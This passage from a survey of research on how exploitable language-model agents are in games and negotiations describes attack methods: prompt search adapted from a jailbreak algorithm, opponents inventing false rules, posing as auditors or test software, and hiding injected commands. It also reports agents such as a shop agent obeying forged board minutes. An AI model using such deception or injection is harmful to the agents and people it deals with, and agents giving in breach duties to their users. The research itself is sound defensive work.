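The exploiter paid out on Planet X early, until the model preferred it. It then used up Planet Y's payouts when the surrogate predicted that the model would choose X, so the model never received them. GPT-3.5 was harder to steer because it kept choosing the other planet occasionally.

The results were different in a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the model received 20 units and could invest some of them. The game tripled the investment, and the exploiter decided how much to return. GPT-3.5 kept investing despite poor returns, and its exploiter made 377 units. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested cautiously and ended up with more than their exploiters, and Gemini-1.5 earned 224 units to its exploiter's 205. Gemini-1.5 therefore earned slightly more than the 200 units it would have kept by never investing,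 even though its exploiter was trained to take as much as possible.

We can't tell from the failures alone whether these models were hard to exploit or the surrogates were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trained the surrogates on games against a partner who returned random amounts, which may not show how a model reacts to a partner who builds trust and then betrays it. An exploiter can also learn strategies that rely on the surrogate's mistakes and won't work on the real model.

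Neither problem invalidates a gain measured against the real target. If that gain is much smaller than the gain against the surrogate, researchers can add the new games to the surrogate's training data and repeat the process.

Zhang and colleagues' models only chose a planet or a number. In a free-text game, the surrogate would have to be a language model trained to copy the target's replies. It would especially need to reproduce the target's reactions to unusual messages, which are rare in ordinary conversations.

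## Searching over prompts and messages

Researchers can improve an exploiter by searching for better instructions instead of training its weights. A program writes several versions of the exploiter's prompt, plays each one against the frozen target and keeps those that earn the most. This lets researchers use a strong commercial model as the exploiter even when they can't access its weights.

People can do the same search by hand. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote the prompts for negotiating agents. Warmth and dominance, two ideas from research on human negotiation, helped explain the agents' results. Some entrants also used prompt injection, writing text that the other model may treat as instructions.

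### The search algorithm

Wang and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method that searches for prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. That method has a language model judge each attempt. Wang and colleagues rank prompts by the opponent's surplus instead, which is what the opponent receives in a game minus its costs. The search has five steps:

1. Start with a pool of prompts. A starting prompt gives the rules, the player's private cost, the format for moves and an instruction to maximise its own payoff.
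2. Write L new versions of each prompt in the pool. They can change how the opponent talks but not the format of its moves.
3. Play each new version against the target for K games and average the opponent's surplus.
4. Keep the M new versions with the highest averages as the next pool.
5. After I rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the best prompt in the pool.

Wang and colleagues set L to 3, M to 4 and I to 5. A search from a single prompt therefore tries 3 prompts in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in each of the last three, or 48 in total.

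Step 4 ranks only the new versions, so the search loses a good prompt if none of its three descendants does well. Researchers could rank the old prompts too, but they would need to replay them each round, because otherwise a prompt that got lucky once would keep its high score.

### Results in four games

The four games include the bargaining game and the auction described earlier. In the bargaining game, a deal leaves 40 points to share after covering each player's cost of 30, and in the auction, the item is worth 30 to each player. The other two games also allow up to ten turns and free messages. In the trading game, a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer who values the goods at 80 try to agree on a price. In the public project game, each player gains 70 if the two players' secret contributions total at least 100, and otherwise both get their contributions back.

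GPT-5.2 played the opponent against six targets, one of which was GPT-5.2 itself. This table gives average results in the bargaining game over 20 new games:

| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | 95% interval | Target after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 to 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 to 65.1 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | 57.5 to 58.2 | −17.9 |
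| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | 50.6 to 59.9 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | 41.0 to 43.8 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 25.3 to 52.9 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the opponent earned about 20 points, the same as from an even split. After the search, it earned between 39 and 65. If the opponent earns more than 40 in a deal, it has talked the target into a loss, even though the target could have refused and got 0.

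The paper's intervals all contain the opponent's surplus after the search. The paper labels them as intervals for the increase in surplus, but they can't be, because the increase against GPT-OSS-120B was 44.5 and its interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. Subtracting the starting surplus gives an increase against GPT-5.2 of between about 5 and 33 points.

The averages also show how many games ended in a deal. For the first five targets, the two players' average surpluses add up to 40, so every game ended in a deal. GPT-5.2's averages, as calculated earlier, imply 13 deals in 20 games, or 65%. The paper's interval supports this, because thirteen games at about 60 points and seven at 0 would give a matching margin of about 13.8 points either side of the average.

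GPT-5.2 was therefore the only target that sometimes avoided a bad deal. But in the deals it accepted, it lost more on average than Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.5.

Results that swing between 0 and 60 also make the search less reliable. Wang and colleagues don't report K, but if they played five games per prompt, each prompt's average would have a standard error of about 13 points. The search could then easily discard the better of two prompts, so a longer search might have gained more against GPT-5.2.

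The opponent also gained in the other three games. Each cell gives its average surplus before and after the search:

| Target | Auction | Trade | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
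| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

In the public project game, the opponent earned the full 70 points in every game against GPT-OSS-120B. The opponent contributed nothing, and GPT-OSS-120B contributed 100 points to a project worth 70 to it.

The target models rank differently in different games. Kimi-K2 lost the least in the public project game but was among the easiest to exploit in the auction. Low measured exploitability in one game is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability in another, even with the same model and search method.

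### How the opponents won

Wang and colleagues sorted the opponents' messages into 21 clusters. Some are ordinary bargaining, such as a low opening offer, a deadline or a question about the other side's lowest price. In others, the opponent invents a constraint, such as a cap on what it can contribute or a cheaper supplier elsewhere. One auction opponent suggested that both players bid about 15, then bid 20 itself.

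In the most blatant messages, opponents misstated the rules, for example by claiming that the scoring worked in reverse. Some opponents posed as an auditor or as the software running the test and threatened penalties for bargaining too long.

Wang and colleagues write that the opponents relied mainly on negotiation tactics, not prompt injection. But about half of the clusters of tactics they list involve false rules, impersonation or commands to ignore earlier instructions, which fits this claim poorly. The clusters may differ in size, though, and we can't tell from them how much each tactic earned.

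Low opening offers probably work because language models make poor use of what they know about the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models work out a partner's preferences early and accurately but don't reliably use them to get better deals. Instead, the opening offers largely determine the final terms.

### Does lying about the rules count as exploitation?

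Exploitability takes the target's strategy as given and measures how much the best opponent can gain under the real rules, regardless of why the target responds as it does. Losses caused by believing a false rule therefore count, even if the target could be said to be playing a different game well. These games allow any message, so lying about the rules is a legal move, much like bluffing in poker. Wang and colleagues also judge adversarial behaviour by its outcome, whatever the message looks like.

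The objection is stronger if real notices can arrive through the same chat. Game theory usually assumes that players know the rules, but a language agent has only text to rely on, and its opponent may have written some of it.

In one exchange, the opponent offered the target 5 points and claimed that the display had swapped the two shares, so the target would really get 95. Accepting earns the target 95 − 30 = 65 points if the claim is true and loses 25 if it is false. A target that expects nothing from further bargaining should accept if it thinks the claim is more than about 28% likely to be true, since 65p − 25(1 − p) is positive when p is above 25/90.

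However, a careful target would put the probability that the claim is true near zero. If it were true, the opponent would be insisting on a deal that leaves it 25 points worse off, and an opponent who wants to earn points has no reason to do that. The target can work this out from the payoffs alone.

Researchers should still report the two kinds of weakness separately because they need different fixes. A target that believes false rules needs a source of rules that the opponent can't imitate, while one that gives in to honest haggling needs a better bargaining strategy. Running the search again, and rejecting any prompt that leads the opponent to make false claims about the rules, would show how much an honest opponent could gain.

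### Hardening the targets

Wang and colleagues also used the lost games to improve the targets. They selected games in which the target ended below zero or, in the auction, the opponent earned at least 25. The target model then summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to its prompt.

Against the same opponent as before, all six targets now made a profit in the bargaining game, from 1.6 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.3 for GPT-5.2. This is a large improvement, but an even split would have earned them 20. The auction opponents no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

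The paper's interval for GPT-5.2's improvement, 20.8 to 24.0 points, is too narrow, because the variation in the target's results before hardening is enough by itself to give a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

The bigger problem is that the opponent's prompt was optimised against the old target. Patched versions of KataGo also beat the exploiters that developers had prepared them for, then lost to new ones. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence, without figures, that the hardened targets withstand re-optimised opponents in most settings, while a minority need more rounds of attack and defence.

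*CoDeL* (2026) shows that a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. It studies agents that read documents or tool outputs containing hidden instructions, not agents that play games. When a defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to under 5% within three rounds, and the defender learned little in later rounds. When the researchers froze the defender and let the attacker adapt, the success rate rose from 27% to 66%. Similarly, a negotiating agent that beats the opponent it trained against may have learned only to recognise that opponent's messages.

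### Searching over emotions and single messages

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searches over a buyer's emotions instead of its whole prompt. Each candidate strategy includes a table of probabilities for moving from one of seven emotions to the next. Before each message, the buyer's prompt specifies which emotion to feel. The search plays the candidates against a fixed seller, keeps the best ones unchanged, and creates others by combining emotion sequences from two candidates and changing a few emotions at random.

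The sellers ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The evolved buyers saved more money and reached deals more often than buyers with no emotional instructions or one fixed emotion. But the search scored each buyer by dividing its savings by 1 + log(rounds). With natural logarithms, a 30% saving scores 0.30 after one round and 0.11 after five. The search therefore favoured quick deals, and a patient buyer could probably have taken more from these sellers.

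An exploiter can also search while it plays. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in repeated negotiations. Before each turn, the agent writes five plans and a candidate message for each. A second model, which has read the earlier negotiations, imitates the opponent and plays out the rest of the conversation after each candidate message. The agent then sends the message with the best simulated result. This improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in both roles of a price negotiation and a resource exchange.

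The method depends on how accurate the imitation is. Suppose the opponent has five turns left and the imitation's probabilities are off by at most 2 percentage points in each. A strategy's simulated payoff can then be wrong by up to 10% of the maximum payoff. The strategy that looks best can fall short of the actual best by up to 20% of the maximum, because the first's simulated payoff may be too high and the second's too low. The paper's theorem gives a bound of only 10%, which omits this doubling.

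Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no negotiating strategy is best against every opponent. For any strategy, there is an opponent who gives in only to a message that the strategy almost never sends. A target could also give in only to a rare message, and a search over a few dozen prompts would almost certainly miss it.

### Training single messages

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, train a small model to write messages that steer the next player's reply. The method changes the small model's weights but rewards each message without playing the game to the end. The title refers to Stackelberg competition, in which one player moves first, anticipating the other's response.

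The researchers applied it to Werewolf and two similar games. Training takes turns from recorded games and does the following for each:

1. A large model writes a draft message, three replies it wants from the next player and three it doesn't want.
2. The small model, called the Refiner, writes eight versions of the draft.
3. A frozen model, called the Measurer, plays the part of the next player. It calculates how likely each of the six replies is after each version.
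4. Each version earns a reward of R = Σ log P(wanted reply) − Σ log P(unwanted reply).
5. Training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely.

If one version of a message makes a wanted reply ten times as likely as another version does, and an unwanted reply half as likely, its reward is higher by log 10 + log 2, or about 3.0. Logarithms are useful because the probability of any exact sentence is tiny, and what matters is how much the message changes that probability.

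Adding the Refiner to Xu and colleagues' LSPO agent raised its win rate from 38.6% to 44.7% in Werewolf games with a random mix of agents. The Refiner also helped agents that ran on GPT-5, although none of the training games came from that model. In a test with 16 people, the human players voted against the refined agent 0.39 times per game, compared with 0.54 for LSPO alone.

Most of the benefit came from training on the wanted replies. In a separate test, an agent that uses only prompts won 18% of its games as the village. A Refiner trained only to avoid unwanted replies left the win rate at 18%, one trained only on wanted replies raised it to 46%, and one trained on the full reward raised it to 52%. With 50 games per test, the difference between 46% and 52% could be due to chance.

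The method looks only one reply ahead, which limits it as a measure of exploitability. A werewolf may get the next player to agree and still lose the vote, because all the players vote. The Refiner also learned to write longer messages, probably because extra rhetoric raised the reward.

The Measurer stands in for any next player, so the Refiner learns general persuasion instead of one target's weaknesses. An earlier version, *Leading the Follower* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), used a Measurer with 8 billion parameters. The 2026 version uses a Measurer with 72 billion parameters and three replies of each type instead of one, but the win rates are almost the same. To measure how exploitable a particular open-weight agent is, researchers could use that agent as the Measurer and then test the Refiner in full games.

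### Search compared with training

| | Prompt search | Message search during play | Training an exploiter's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Dozens of prompts, each played several times | Several simulated conversations before every message | Often hundreds of thousands of replies from the target |
| Access | Games against the target and their payoffs | Records of earlier games against the target | Games against the target, and the exploiter's own weights |
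| What limits coverage | Tactics that the rewriting model thinks of | A few messages per turn, and the accuracy of the imitation | Tactics that the exploiter happens to try in training |

Even with 20 games per prompt, a search over 60 prompts would need at most 6,000 replies from the target, since the target speaks in five of the ten turns in each game. The training run in the earlier example needed 256,000 replies.

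*TERMS-Bench* used an automatic prompt search to improve a GPT-5 negotiator, with Claude Opus 4.6 reading the results and proposing changes. The search gave Claude only the information the negotiator would have during a game, so that the new instructions couldn't rely on the other side's private information. An attacker's search needs the same restriction if researchers want to know what a real opponent could gain.

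Training can make up for a model's smaller size. Liu and colleagues report that their trained 30-billion-parameter buyer earned more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. But they didn't search for the best prompts for the larger models, so the result doesn't show that training works better than searching over prompts.

Both methods have succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B in different games. Piche and colleagues' trained exploiter claimed that scissors beat rock, and Wang and colleagues' search-based opponent offered deals that no player who understood the payoffs would accept. This suggests that GPT-OSS-120B is generally vulnerable to misleading claims about payoffs.

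Researchers can also combine the methods by starting an exploiter's training with the best prompt from a search. The exploiter would then win some games from the start, which helps with sparse reward.

### Newer targets and newer opponents

Newer models have since replaced several of these targets. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 to the GPT-6 models, and Qwen3.8 27B has succeeded Qwen3-32B. Tests of the newer models give partial evidence about how exploitable they are.

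Foster fitted an opponent to each model's choices in matching pennies and scored it on separate replies. The opponent earned 24% more than its equilibrium payoff against GPT-6 Luna and 26% more against Claude Haiku 5.5. When these two models could use a random-number tool, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The game has only two moves and no chat, so the result doesn't cover persuasion.

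In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model bargained over a price. An even split scored 1, a 90–10 split scored 0.36 and no deal scored 0. When the agents learned each other's exact limits, rather than only that a deal was possible, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Wang and colleagues' opponents often asked targets for their lowest price, and the Grok result suggests that answering honestly can hurt the target. But none of the agents in *Who Should Know What?* had instructions optimised to exploit the other.

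*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) includes hostile opponents that inject instructions, try to extract private information or refuse to cooperate. Across 17 models, agents broke their duty to the user in some way in 48% of agreements, for example by accepting terms that the user had asked to approve first. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, represented its user faithfully in 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based agent. Opponents that adapted to each model would probably do more damage.

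The choice of opponent also matters. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded books for employees, found that an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did, though those instructions were not optimised against a particular target. Still, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the opponent throughout, so a newer model running the same search may gain more, even against the targets that were hardest to exploit.

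## Cross-play against unseen agents and people

Finding an exploiter by training or search takes a lot of compute, and the result tests only one target. Researchers more often have an agent play other agents, or people, and look at the results. Cross-play is a weak search for a best response, but it tests many agents at once and includes opponents that nobody designed with the target in mind.

### The cross-play matrix

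Researchers arrange the results in a matrix. Each row is an agent, each column an opponent, and each cell holds the row agent's average payoff against that opponent. If the two seats in a game differ, the agents play both and the cell averages the row agent's payoffs from the two seats, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) define it in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* The diagonal cells hold the self-play results.

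Here is an invented matrix for a two-player bluffing game with a value of 0, in chips per hand:

| | A | B | C | D | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| D | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

D wins 0.30 chips per hand from A, and a best response would win at least as much, so A's exploitability is at least 0.30. Without D in the pool, A would look like the best agent, because it beats both B and C. C's worst result is a loss of only 0.05 chips per hand, but the pool may lack an agent that can exploit it more.

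The worst result among many pairings is partly bad luck, so researchers need to replay that pairing in new games. Picking the best of many messages in a search similarly favors lucky results.

Researchers also compute the gap between self-play and cross-play, which is the average of the matrix's diagonal cells minus the average of the others. The gap is useful in games where the players can gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game where the agents play both seats, it is always 0, because one agent's gain is another's loss.

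### Why self-play partners fail with strangers

Reinforcement learning researchers found this gap in cooperative games. In Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves struggled with new partners. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) credits the general finding to Carroll and colleagues.

Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a few hints. Two agents that train together can settle on a private code, in which a hint about red might mean "discard your oldest card". A stranger who takes the hint literally will play the wrong card. A training method called Other-Play counters this by randomly relabelling interchangeable things, such as the colours, for one partner, so private codes stop working.

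Language agents have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. They share a score of 10 points for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Two agents who agree on whether the light means "cat" or "dog" score 10 together, but two who disagree score −10. Removing the wall earns 5 with any sensible partner.

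Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", which worked well when it played with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. Later models haven't clearly improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 does.

A low cross-play score shows that an agent's self-play score can depend on a partner who shares its habits, but it isn't exploitation, because nobody gains from it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told thirteen models that the other players ran the same model, and two of them consistently beat the equilibrium benchmark in two-player games. However, knowing that the partner is a copy doesn't always help. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 this, it almost stopped removing the wall, and it switched the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

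Self-play can also be misleading about how an agent treats others. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves but defected when they played an 8-billion-parameter model that defected.

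### Building a held-out population

A held-out population is a set of opponents that researchers use only for testing. An opponent is no longer held out if researchers tune the agent's prompt against it or use it to choose which version of the agent to keep.

Copies of one model count as little more than one opponent because they share its habits. Foster's Gemma 4, for example, would pick the first option in every copy. If the results of k opponents have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average carries as much information as

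k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent opponents. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1.

Different models may also behave alike. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), 15 agents played 1,049 games in which one agent asked for money and the other had instructions to keep it. Which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in the results, while which agent asked for it explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. The holders' instructions may account for part of this difference, since some models follow instructions more strictly than others.

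Rewording the requests did not change the results, but Wang and colleagues' search tripled GPT-5.2's earnings against GPT-OSS-120B by changing only its prompt. A new prompt can therefore amount to a new opponent, but probably only if it was written to beat the target.

A similarity score helps count distinct partners in cooperative games. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides what two agents earn together by what they earn with their own copies. If each earns 10 with its copy and they earn 9 together, the score is 0.9, and the method would tend to group them as one kind of partner. The score is undefined in a zero-sum game, because every agent averages 0 against its copy. Researchers can instead check whether two opponents do about equally well against every target.

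Training runs with different random seeds can produce different opponents, but changing other training details may add little variety. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents with 22 versions of Other-Play, varying settings such as the network's depth and the learning rate schedule. After they dropped the 11 versions that did badly in self-play, agents scored an average of 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. But they tested only one cooperative game, and Other-Play is designed to prevent private codes, so ordinary self-play might produce more variety.

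They also recommend using each trained agent in only one pairing per version. Otherwise a few weak agents appear in many cells, and the results look more certain than they are.

Scripted opponents can use tactics that a polite language model would rarely try, such as refusing every offer until the last turn. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition is one possible source of scripted opponents. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 15th edition, which covered sequences of deals and supply-chain trading.

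### Multi-agent KTO in Werewolf

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to play nine-player Werewolf, with three werewolves against six villagers. The model first imitated games that 17 expert players had annotated. It then played alongside a mix of other models, and the researchers labelled its moves good or bad. Poisoning a werewolf was good, for example, and a speech that got the speaker voted out was usually bad. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 labelled moves.

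To compare models, the researchers had one play all the villagers and another play all the werewolves, with 100 games per pair:

| Opponent | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% |
| Imitation only, 72 billion parameters | 58% |
| Hybrid of a learned policy and a language model | 53% |
| Imitation only, 14 billion parameters | 51% |

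The paper reports an average of 61%, which includes the 50% that the model scores against itself. Easy wins over GPT-4o-mini raise this average a lot. No opponent beat the model, so this matrix gives no evidence that it is exploitable. But the model had trained with at least four of the six opponents, so this was mostly not a test against unseen agents. When the researchers replaced one special role with another that was absent from this training stage, the model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 65% to 46%.

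They also compared two 14-billion-parameter versions, one trained only against itself and the other against the mix of models. The self-play version won 62% of games against the model it started from, but only 44% against GPT-4o and 29% against the hybrid. The other version won 52%, 63% and 45% against the same opponents, respectively. Here too, some of the opponents had appeared in training.

The model's best-known result is a 60% win rate against expert human players, which Ye and colleagues report in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper. It won 12 of 20 games, 5 of 10 as the villagers and 7 of 10 as the werewolves. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

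The opponents were 14 people who had each played over 1,000 games of Werewolf. They filled 90 seats across the 20 games, so each played about six. They weren't told beforehand that some players were AI, but the researchers asked them to judge which ones were, so they would have known in later games. The paper describes no practice against the model and no reward for finding its weaknesses. The result shows that the model can compete with strong players, but it provides little evidence about how exploitable the model is.

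One recorded game suggests a weakness that the experts might have found with more time. The human werewolves attacked one of their own team, and the model's Witch used her only healing potion to save him. He then claimed to be the Seer. Three of the model's six players voted with the werewolves to eliminate the real Seer, partly because the real Seer's speech had been so short. The model still won, but a team that played it repeatedly could learn to make longer speeches than the real Seer.

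### People who set out to beat an agent

People playing a game usually try to win in the usual ways. An exploiter earns more when the target loses more, can attack the same agent repeatedly, and knows what has worked for others. Knowing what has worked matters because good attacks are rare. If one expert in fifty would think of a particular trick, there is only about a 25% chance that at least one of 14 experts will. Once someone finds it, everyone can use it, as happened when people copied the ring attack on KataGo.

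*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) gave people more chance to adapt by telling its 160 recruits which players were AI and having each recruit play ten games in a row. When either the agent or a person took one seat in a group of six people, the two won about equally often. But the win rates are averaged over all the games. Comparing people's first games with their last would show whether they were learning to beat the agent.

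*Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition in which people attacked through the prompts they wrote for their agents. The 253 entrants tested prompts against each other in practice negotiations, got feedback from a preliminary round and had five more days to revise. Every agent then negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations total.

The entry that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the other agents reveal what they would accept. Whenever an agent then offered worse terms, the entry asked "how am I supposed to do that?" All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a command that worked on one was likely to work on many, and the result doesn't show that it would work on other models. The ranking also rewarded agents for leaving the other side satisfied, which gave entrants a reason not to exploit their opponents as much as they could. This entry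 came in the bottom 4% on that measure.

People also negotiated with these agents. By the time of the report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, about six each. They could face a different agent each time, so they had little chance to learn any one agent's habits.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) exposed an agent to more persistent people. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month and lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would drop the codes, but it brought them back within days.

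In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a "CEO" agent to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. Shared blind spots make a copy of an agent a poor test opponent as well as a poor supervisor.

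The staff stopped pressing for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One staff member got the agents to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Later the attacks slowed as the novelty wore off, so a drop in successful attacks at that point could have reflected only the staff's loss of interest.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the trial lasted three weeks, and the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase. In the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, a reporter forged company papers and board minutes suspending the CEO agent's powers and all for-profit sales. Both the shop agent and the CEO agent accepted them and made everything free. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red,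 as Toohey (2025) reports in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, suggested that the agent may have failed because it had accumulated more text than it could handle. Newer models may cope better with long histories and forged papers.

| Trial | People | Chance to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 14 expert players | About six games each, with no warning that AI was playing |
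| *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* | 160 recruits | Ten games in a row, knowing which players were AI |
| *Advancing AI Negotiations* | 253 prompt writers | Practice, feedback and five days to revise |
| Anthropic, office shop | Staff | Months of attempts on an agent that kept changing |
| Slashdot, newsroom shop | Reporters | Three weeks of attempts |

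None of these trials meets all the conditions for measuring exploitability with people. To meet them, researchers would freeze the agent, pay participants according to how much it loses, and share every successful trick with the whole group. The most successful participant would then play a new set of games, and the researchers would report the result along with the hours the group had spent looking for tricks.

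## Why arena ratings understate exploitability

An arena is a platform where many agents play each other and a rating system ranks them by their results. It collects the same data as a cross-play matrix but usually publishes one number per agent. An agent can rank first even if one opponent beats it every time.

### Elo and TrueSkill

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, needs only the result of each game. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, it gives each player i a rating r_i and predicts that i beats j with probability

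P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A 200-point lead therefore means a predicted win rate of 76%. After each game, the rating changes to

r_i + K × (S − P)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, often 16 or 32. If K is 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for winning and drops 24 for losing. Many arenas fit all the ratings to the full record at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same prediction formula.

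TrueSkill stores two numbers per agent, an estimate of its skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It also works for team games and games with more than two players. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition for language agents at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, starts every agent at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. With the usual settings, a newcomer that beats another newcomer rises to about 29, and its uncertainty falls to about 7.2. When two equally rated agents each have an uncertainty of 1, the winner gains only about 0.1.

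Both systems assume that a single number can measure skill. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, they predict that A beats C more often than it beats B. This prediction fails in rock-paper-scissors, where Elo gives all three moves the same rating and predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

### A leader that always loses to one opponent

Suppose 20 agents play a two-player game with no draws, and every pair plays equally often. Agent A beats 18 ordinary agents 90% of the time but always loses to agent X. X wins only 20% of its games against the ordinary agents, which are evenly matched with each other.

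| | A | Each ordinary agent | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against A | – | 10% | 100% |
| Win rate against an ordinary agent | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Win rate against X | 0% | 80% | – |
| Average win rate | 85% | 49% | 24% |
| Elo rating | 298 | 0 | −189 |
| Worst win rate | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A leads the table by almost 300 points, and Elo predicts that it will beat X 94% of the time, but it loses every game against X. With K at 32, each loss lowers A's rating by about 30 points. A regains about 1.7 points per game against the other 18 agents, so its rating stays high. If both sides have equal chances in this game, the game's value is a 50% win rate, and A's exploitability is 50 percentage points, the maximum.

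If nobody enters X, A wins 90% of its games and the table shows no weakness. X's developer has little reason to enter it, because it would finish last. Similarly, the exploiter that beat the Go program KataGo lost to human amateurs.

The ordinary entrants have little reason to prepare for A either. If one of them learned to beat A every time, its average win rate would rise by less than 5 percentage points. Raising its win rate against the other 17 ordinary agents from 50% to 60% would add about 9 points. A team that wants a high rating therefore gains more by improving against the whole field.

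Entrants may also know nothing about their opponent. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models play computer-generated betting games without telling them who they were playing or what had happened in earlier deals. In a separate test against fixed programs, the models earned about 0.7 chips more per game when they could read the program's strategy. That gain is about as large as the lead that the top model, GPT-6 Astra, had over the average entrant.

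### Cycles and copies

If agent A beats the ordinary agents, they beat agent X, and X beats A, then any single ranking gets at least one of these pairings wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues found such a cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, which judges positions, won 70% of its games against a version that relied on its policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version always beat another program, Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

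Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo with extra numbers for each player that describe cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The extended version predicted the right favourite in all three matchups. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate these ratings by entering copies of an agent.

Extra copies of an agent distort ordinary averages too. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each 99% of the time, so all three average 50%. If someone enters a second copy of R, Q's average rises to 66% and P's falls to 34%, although neither has changed. In the 20-agent arena, ten copies of X would push A's average below those of the ordinary agents, while extra copies of the ordinary agents would raise it.

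Language-model arenas are likely to contain near-copies because many entrants build on the same model. In the NeurIPS competition, four of the top five performers in the small-model division used Qwen3-8B.

### Nash averaging and deviation ratings

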